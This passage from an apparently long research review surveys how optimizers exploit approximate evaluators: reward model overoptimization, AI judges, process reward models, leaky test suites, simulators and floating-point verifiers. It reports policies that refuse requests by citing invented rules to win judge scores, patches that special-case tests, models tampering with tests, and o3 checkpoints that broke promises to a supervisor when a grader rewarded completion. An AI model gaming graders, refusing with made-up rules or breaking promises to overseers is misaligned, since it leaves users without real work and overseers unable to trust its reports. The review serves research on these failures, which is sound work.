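Occasional random choices solve the problem when the learner explores too little, but not when it explores too much. If the learner picks at random with probability 1/t in round t, it makes only about 14 random choices in a million rounds, yet its average loss per round approaches zero. These choices eventually make the exact posterior concentrate on the right option. An approximation whose error is bounded in the variational direction must then concentrate there too, because error measured in that direction is large when the approximation gives probability to options that have almost none under the posterior.

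Phan and colleagues' proofs use approximations designed to fail, and no adversary chooses the options. They also simulated ordinary mean-field inference with 50 options over 3,000 rounds. Adding random exploration reduced regret, which suggests that the algorithm had explored too little without it.

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, found that bounding the KL divergence in both directions is enough for a related method. Their learner ranks each option by an optimistic estimate, a high percentile of its approximate posterior. The percentile is less extreme than usual, roughly the 99th instead of the 99.99th in round 10,000, because approximation errors matter more in the tails. For options with yes-or-no rewards, regret over T rounds then grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the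 error never shrinks.

*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) shows that exact Thompson sampling requires control of the error only at the option it chooses, while an approximate version must also be accurate at the true best option. Mallick (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, obtains the best known regret bound for a broad class of problems by deliberately widening the posterior, whereas mean-field narrows it. More width is not always better, however, because regret does not rise or fall steadily with it, as *Bandits via Additive Quantized Representations* (2026) notes. Some particular approximate methods also have good guarantees. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) proves that regret grows more slowly than T when sampling uses Langevin dynamics, a random walk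 guided by the posterior's slope.

The danger is smaller if the data do not depend on the evaluator's choices. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, proves that in online prediction, an approximation that stays close to the exact posterior does almost as well, with an added loss that depends on the approximation error. A forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever they predicted, so they can discover their mistakes. An overseer who stops auditing a type of action because it looks safe is more like the learner who never tries A.

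### Optimizers working against a variational bound

The examples of misranking and narrow intervals follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any evaluator that uses these approximations. But there is very little direct evidence of what happens when a strong optimizer is run against a variational evaluator.

The closest evidence comes from diffusion language models, which start with masked text and can fill in several words at once, in varying orders. Reinforcement learning normally needs the probability of a complete answer to raise it for good answers and lower it for bad ones, but calculating that probability is impractical for these models. Developers often use the ELBO instead, as *LLaDA2.1* (2026) describes for a large model.

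Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiPOD* that training can lower the ELBO of a bad answer without making the answer less likely. Suppose the answer has a log probability of −20 and an ELBO of −21. Training might reduce the ELBO to −25 by lowering the log probability to −24, or by widening the gap between the two from 1 to 5. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, an ELBO-based method improved at first and then became unstable. They attribute the instability to the widening gap. To keep the gap small, they added a term that raises the ELBO on the model's own answers. This made training more stable and increased the reward.

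*SPG* (2025) uses the lower bound to make good answers more likely and an upper bound to make bad answers less likely, so widening either gap worsens the training objective. Jiang and colleagues reply that the upper bound requires an approximation, and that a training step can still go in the wrong direction while the gaps are wide.

The gap may not be the only cause of instability. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *GDSD* that the procedure these models use to generate text does not match the distribution behind the ELBO, which adds a separate error. Their method avoids the ELBO and improved test accuracy by up to 19.6% on planning tasks. However, *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that an ELBO-based method for image generation reached a high benchmark score about 4.7 times faster than an alternative that tracks each generation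 step. In all of these studies, the ELBO estimates how likely the model is to produce an answer, while a separate reward measures the answer's quality. The studies are therefore evidence that training can exploit a variational gap, but not that it can deceive an overseer by doing so.

Variational reward models are closer to that case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses amortized variational inference in a reward model meant to resist exploitation, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a variational model to infer what users want from a few examples. Other Bayesian reward models, such as the one in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. If a policy still earned inflated scores from a variational reward model, researchers would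 again find it hard to tell how much of the error came from the approximation. They could find out by comparing the approximation with a long MCMC run on a reward model small enough to allow one.

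## How well do learned reward models and AI judges withstand optimization?

Researchers need to know the true value of many answers to find out when optimizing against a learned reward model starts to make a policy worse, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) therefore replaced human raters with a large reward model. They used this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the results. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could easily calculate a smaller model's approximation error.

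### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues optimized language models against the small reward models and tracked the gold score. It typically rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

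The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 point when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 147 candidates. With 24 million candidates the gain is back to zero, so the selected answer is no better on average than the first one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

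The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 points at a divergence of 7.4 and falls to zero at 55. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, and larger models did better because their b was smaller. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain to 1.79 points and moves it to a divergence of 20.

More training data also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

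In these experiments, a KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, so stopping early would have worked equally well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods.

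The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest explanation of overoptimization, which is that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed. Under those conditions, the answers would keep improving, as they did in the earlier example with up to a million candidates. Some of the errors must therefore be heavy-tailed or depend on the quality of the answer.

### How much preference data is enough?

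Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. In their theory, the gold scores of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developers have M comparisons, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

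$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p, or about 2pM, are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew which of these was best could gain only as much as the maximum of that many normal draws, which grows very slowly with the number of draws. Moving the policy beyond the distance set by the logarithm of the amount of data cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization.

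To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each could produce. This peak grew roughly like √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. The experiments clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but are less decisive against growth proportional to ln M, which fits the smallest reward model about equally well. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and never trained a new one, so the formula has not been tested against the kind of optimizer that developers mostly use.

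Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that it and related methods still deteriorate in a similar way when the policy moves too far.

### AI judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao's design with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. They trained smaller models to predict its scores, which run from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. On a fixed set of answers, the two types agreed with the gold judge about equally well.

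When policies were trained against judges that did not reason, their scores from those judges rose while their gold scores fell, as in Gao's experiments. With reasoning judges, the gold scores also rose very high. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to refuse requests by citing invented rules and then declare the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rewarded this even though its instructions included a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

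The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, one of these policies, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons. The gold scores alone would have made it look as if the reasoning judges had solved overoptimization.

An optimizer can find such weaknesses without a hint. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that discovered its judge's sensitivity to certain keywords, although nothing in the history of earlier changes pointed to it. Another judge in the paper rated the quality of code in 54 repositories. Several rounds of better instructions, with stricter definitions and checks, didn't bring its ratings much closer to the experts'. Making it write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the experts by 9.3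 percentage points, but only to 52%.

A judge that follows its instructions correctly can also reward a bad answer if the instructions are wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) asked eleven language models to write scoring rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. In a rubric written by Claude Sonnet, the criterion for this probability gave full marks to "0.0%", treating the lack of trials as proof of no effect. An answer that asserted this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

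Across 150 questions, an attacking model that could read the rubric found a dishonest answer scoring at least as high as the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which model had written the rubric. These percentages depend heavily on another AI system that classifies whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, changing only that system's configuration raised the measured rate from 33% to 67% or 76%, depending on the configuration.

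### Scoring each step of a solution

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, which should make it harder to earn a high score with bad reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three open process reward models for mathematics. Two, from the Skywork family, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the score after the last step is the solution's overall score. The third, from the Qwen family, checks for errors, and the lowest step score is the overall score.

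Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics usually moved the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, responded less consistently to real errors. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score by an average of 0.78 for the Qwen model but only 0.15 for the Skywork model.

Tiwari and colleagues then optimized text directly to raise the scores of flawed solutions, and measured the effect on eight solutions that they had not used in the search:

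| Process reward model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The Qwen model resisted this search completely but failed under reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The policy's reward from the Qwen model reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors.

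The direct search had to work with a solution that still contained its wrong step, whereas the policy could leave out the steps altogether. The wrong step probably kept the lowest score down in the direct search. An evaluator's resistance to one kind of search is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another that can reach different answers.

Against the smaller Skywork model, training raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. (The paper's summary gives rewards above 0.9 for the trained policies in general.) To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward on these problems was 0.246 for the starting policy, 0.641 for the trained policy, and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395-point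 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but accuracy was so low that this is hardly evidence of better reasoning.

The policy in these tests was small and could solve almost none of the problems before training, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy on easier problems might have gained some real accuracy along with the inflated score.

### An experiment with an exact true reward

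A gold model can be wrong, as the invented refusals showed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. In this task, an authorization policy allows or blocks an action, such as an AI agent's use of a tool, based on ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them all.

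A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by naming the features behind it. A set of features is sufficient if it guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the named features that matter) and recall (the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation names). Suppose three features determine a decision and the explanation names those three and five others. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its reward is 0.55. An evaluator that checks only for sufficiency would give the same explanation full marks.

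Arunkumar and colleagues built this sufficiency evaluator and six other flawed ones. Before any training, they measured each one's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. Ties count as half an error. They then trained the model against each evaluator, starting from a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs:

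| Evaluator | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the stated decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
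| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an AI judge to identify the named features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

When trained against the sufficiency evaluator, the model learned to name more and more features. In one run, the evaluator's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true reward fell to 0.667. The recall evaluator, which also doesn't penalize superfluous features, led to the same padding. With the evaluator that checked only the decision, the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. Training works by comparing the scores of the answers in a batch, and these were usually identical because the model almost always stated the decision correctly.

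With error rates of 15% and 30%, noisy evaluators left the model below its starting level, about as low as the sufficiency evaluator did, so Arunkumar and colleagues understate the result when they say that noise "dilutes" learning. But the noisy evaluators gave scores even lower than the true ones, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency evaluator gave a near-perfect score.

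The last three evaluators in the table did little or no harm because they still ranked most explanations correctly. The AI judge, a Claude Haiku model, only had to identify which features an explanation named, and a program calculated the reward from its list. A single run on such a limited task is weak evidence about judges that assess the overall quality of an answer.

Selection error alone did not predict damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with exact training. The decision-only evaluator had by far the highest error but caused less damage than the sufficiency evaluator. The researchers also needed to know whether an evaluator's errors were optimistic and how often it would give every answer in a batch the same score. They used all three to fit a formula in which damage is proportional to selection error times the share of training steps that change the model. For a given value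 of that product, optimistic evaluators did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency evaluator lowered true reward by 0.218 points in the original experiments, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with different software and hardware, some of which also used a different model. True reward fell in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, but none accounted for it. Optimistic evaluators again did more damage, by a factor of 3.2, though the uncertainty range is 1.0 to 10.5. In one of the new runs, the decision-only evaluator did as much damage as the sufficiency evaluator, while the score it gave stayed near the maximum.

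The audit worked partly because some of the test explanations were padded. A low selection error is less reassuring when exploitable answers are rare. In the 100-plan example, the evaluator misranks only 2% of pairs, a lower selection error than that of any flawed evaluator in the table, but a maximizer always picks the worthless plan.

### Do models learn to aim at the grader?

In most of these experiments, the policies probably found the evaluators' errors by trial and error. A model that understands it is in training could instead work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. It could then exploit rare errors that gradual training would probably miss.

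*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a model that optimizes for a high score and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a case in which the two would behave differently. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

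To measure the tendency, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses its grader's preferred style in 90% of its programs and the second copy uses that style in 20%, the gap in the grader's favour is 70 points. The documents had to give users a different preference from the grader's, because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it.

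Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The grader's gap clearly grew on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

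They then set honesty against success. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

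The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership preferred a completed task in that version of the documents.

Training that rewarded cheating also strengthened the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original.

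This is good evidence that training can move a model from reaching high scores by accident towards aiming at them, but the evidence that ordinary training increases this aiming comes from a single run. The tasks were mostly short, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results. When the researchers checked the method on a model they had trained to please users, the model still showed a slight preference for the grader on three of four tests, which they attribute to weak training of that model. They also told the models what the grader preferred, whereas a model would have to discover an approximation error before it could exploit it.

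### From small models to frontier training

Apart from the o3 study, the training experiments in this section used policies with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger reward models did better in Gao's experiments, but the problem may not shrink as models grow, because the optimizers grow too. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly mattered, though they tested only two sizes. They also say that their systems were not powerful enough to exploit a reward model deliberately, and suggest that more capable systems could break the trends they measured.

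A synthetic gold reward also tends to make overoptimization look milder than it is. Gao and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower bound, because a gold model and the models trained on its labels may share errors, and an answer that exploits a shared error scores well on both. They expect the underestimate to grow as the trained models approach the gold model in size. The measurements also do not capture the ways the gold model itself departs from what people want. The exact reward in Arunkumar's experiment avoids both problems, but only for a narrow task that a program can check completely.

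For these reasons, the small experiments are better evidence that a failure can happen than of when it will happen in a frontier model. The peak of Gao's curve and the 43% share due to style could be quite different in other settings. The damage estimates failed to replicate even among models of similar size, which is a reason to distrust any such number outside the setting that produced it.

There is more direct evidence that frontier models pursue scores. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* states that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as playing down problems in their work, though this behaviour is still somewhat incoherent. Højmark and colleagues cite METR, an independent evaluator, which found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. They also cite Anthropic's finding that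 Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments that are easier to exploit from those that are harder, and that this distinction became sharper during training.

A cheating rate does not measure how much true quality a model lost by optimizing its score. A developer would need careful human ratings of answers from many points in a training run to draw Gao's curve for a frontier model. The synthetic design was meant to avoid that expense.

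## Can tests, simulators and formal checkers be exploited too?

Test suites, physics simulators and proof checkers evaluate by running a program, not by predicting what people would say, but they still approximate. A test suite tries a program on a few inputs, a simulator advances in time steps, and a computer stores numbers with limited precision. Each approximation leaves errors that an optimizer can find.

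### How many accepted answers are right?

Suppose a model gets 1% of its attempts at a task right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. The 2% is the checker's false positive rate. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts all 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 34% of the accepted answers are right. If a share p of attempts is right and the false positive rate is f, then

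$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. A person who keeps trying until an answer passes will need about 34 attempts on average, and that answer will be wrong two times in three. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. If the model were right half the time, 98% of the answers the original checker accepted would be right.

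Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short Python tasks. They accepted solutions that passed a benchmark's original tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on them. Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so these models could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they made. One wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers and was accepted because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

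More attempts can also lower the average quality of accepted answers, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model gets 50% of attempts right on half of the tasks and 1% on the other half, with the same checker. With one attempt per task, 94% of the accepted answers are right. With unlimited attempts, every task ends with an accepted answer, but only 66% of them are right, because most of the hard tasks that had no accepted answer get a wrong one. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts is three. With the same weighting, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined. Current models would solve most of these simple tasks on the first attempt, but the arithmetic applies to any task that a model rarely gets right.

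### How often do test suites accept wrong programs?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a fix must pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches for 49 of these tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem. In 11 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. One of the patches set the required encryption variables only for the exact file names in the tests.

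The first version of the paper reported 28.6%, which Arunkumar and colleagues quote as 28.5%. The figure fell because the supposed exploits in three tasks turned out to be the correct fix. Rajan found an average rate of 57.8% with a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as on the tests. The attackers also saw the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which a model in training would not. Without those lines, the stronger attacker succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. Some of the differences may be harmless, since a problem can have several valid fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem description mentions lowers the two headline rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

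Wrong patches also pass tests when nobody asks for them. Rajan examined 873 passing patches from the training data of an open coding agent. On a case in the problem description, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. One patch checked for the tests' random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. Among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on another benchmark, DeepSWE, a strict review confirmed only 12 as wrong. TestJack, a separate audit with different rules, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, so the true rate is very uncertain.

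A simpler check is to damage a correct answer and see whether it still passes. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the reference fix still got full marks after one block of its changes was removed. Rajan's direct attacks found exploits in only 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks. Unlike an attacker's search for a working shortcut, deleting part of a fix reveals requirements that nobody tests.

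Stricter tests catch more errors but can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project whose strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Its researchers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the reference fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the tests for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks could reject a correct patch.

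Several groups now audit checkers before training. Arunkumar and colleagues cite two studies. Ray's feeds checkers unusual inputs to find exploitable bugs, and Zhang's found that a measure of how leaky a test suite is could predict how much wrong output the suite would reward. Repairs are harder to get right. When Rajan had an AI system write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the usable tests rejected the reference fix. An AI judge declared seven tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

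Human engineers also leave gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, yet Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. One patch implemented a security option by rejecting only the two arguments that the tests tried. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its training tasks were audited in advance, but 305 fixes were still merged during training as the system became more capable. An audit can test a checker only against the attackers available at the time, and training may produce a stronger attacker.

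### How much checker error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. For each group of answers to the same problem, they reversed all the test results together with a set probability. When that probability was 20% or less, the model scored within one point of a normally trained model, and at 30% it scored about two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and the data at 20% are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

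The algorithm compares answers within a group, so a reversal pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction. With 20% reversals, the average push is 80% minus 20%, or 60% of its normal strength, so the model learns more slowly but still moves towards correct answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, gave the checker consistent errors instead. Their models learned to add and subtract decimals, with these results:

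| Checker's error | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

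The two keywords had different effects because a model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, whereas to include "python", the models wrote code they could not run and made up its output.

The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but training went worse. In another test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them, but the models still learned arithmetic. One switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

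Both papers can be right because they study different kinds of error. If a checker randomly misjudges 20% of answers, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, however they are written, so the only way to raise the average score is to be right more often. If the checker accepts any answer that contains a keyword, such an answer earns 1 whether or not it is right. If 1% of wrong answers contain the keyword at first, the false positive rate starts at 1% and approaches 100% as the model learns to use the keyword. In the experiment with near misses, the rate was almost 100% after about 50 steps.

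Plesner and colleagues point out that their artificial noise does not represent lasting blind spots. They also tried AI judges in place of the tests. With a small judge, the model's best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 in normal training, and its true score later fell while the score the judge gave it rose. With a larger judge, the best score was 0.871. These are single runs, but they fit the explanation that the danger comes from consistent errors.

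Percentages from different experiments are also hard to compare. In the authorization experiment of Arunkumar and colleagues, 15% noise left the model worse than at the start, but the 15% applied separately to each of ten features, so the noise affected about 80% of the answers. The damage also depended on the training algorithm. Without a limit on the size of each update, the same noise reduced the true reward to 0.083.

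A test suite with a blind spot passes the same wrong program every time, but this does harm only if the model learns to exploit it during training. Egashira and colleagues found that a phrase the checker wrongly rewarded usually died out if it was rare at the start and tended to occur in worse answers. This may be why training with leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems in a preregistered experiment that Rajan cites.

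### Free energy in simulators

A simulator calculates motion in small time steps, and the simplest way to do this is Euler's method. It assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, the energy should never change, but Euler's method multiplies it at every step by

$$1 + (\omega h)^2$$

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωh is 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps. If the weight bounces ten times faster, its energy doubles at every step.

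*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes an early experiment in which Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator approximated motion with Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary movements. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

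In a later project with soft robots, the simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground during one long step, before the simulator registered a collision, and the force that pushed the cells back out moved the robots along. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum size, changed how the time step was calculated and added more damping on contact with the ground.

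Learned simulators have errors that optimizers can exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and even made fireballs disappear as they formed. These tricks do not work in the real game. The player could also see the network's internal state, which made the network's errors easier to exploit.

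Researchers chose these anecdotes because they were surprising, so the collections cannot show how often such exploits occur.

### Mathematical search on a grid

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects such as dense packings. A language model writes search programs, scoring code rates the best object that each program finds, and the model then modifies the programs with the highest scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and calls the choice of scoring code critical. A single program can try millions of objects, so the search has many chances to exploit any error in that code.

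Scoring code often checks only a limited number of points for a condition that should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the code checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at all 101 points, but it is negative everywhere in between.

Terence Tao, one of the researchers, describes similar exploits in a blog post about the project. One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. The code accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot. Exact arithmetic prevents this. Another problem was to find the largest shape that can move around a right-angled bend in a corridor. If the code checks the shape's position only at certain moments, the shape can cut through the wall between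 those moments. The team therefore counted only the parts of the shape that they could prove stay inside the corridor throughout the movement.

The same approach works for the function on the grid. If its slope is never steeper than L, it cannot fall by more than 0.005L between a grid point and the nearest midpoint. Code that requires a value of at least 0.005L at every grid point will never accept a function that becomes negative. Its only remaining errors are pessimistic ones, in which it rejects a valid function.

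### Rounding errors in formal verifiers

A neural-network verifier tries to prove statements such as "no slight change to this image will change the network's answer". Researchers call a verifier complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. This guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again, because the result is rounded.

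Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's guarantees about an ordinary trained network. They found images that changed the network's answer although the verifier had ruled this out. Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed networks in which rounding errors hid a backdoor, so a complete verifier certified behaviour that the networks did not have. Making tiny random changes to the networks' weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible.

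Sound arithmetic replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value, and always rounds the ends outwards. The sum of 10¹⁶ and 1 becomes the range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ + 2. Subtracting 10¹⁶ leaves the range from 0 to 2, which contains the right answer, 1, whereas ordinary rounding gives 0. The ranges widen as the calculation goes on, so a sound verifier is slower and sometimes cannot reach a verdict.

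The proof must also account for rounding in the network's own calculations. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for either.

### Approximation errors and plain bugs

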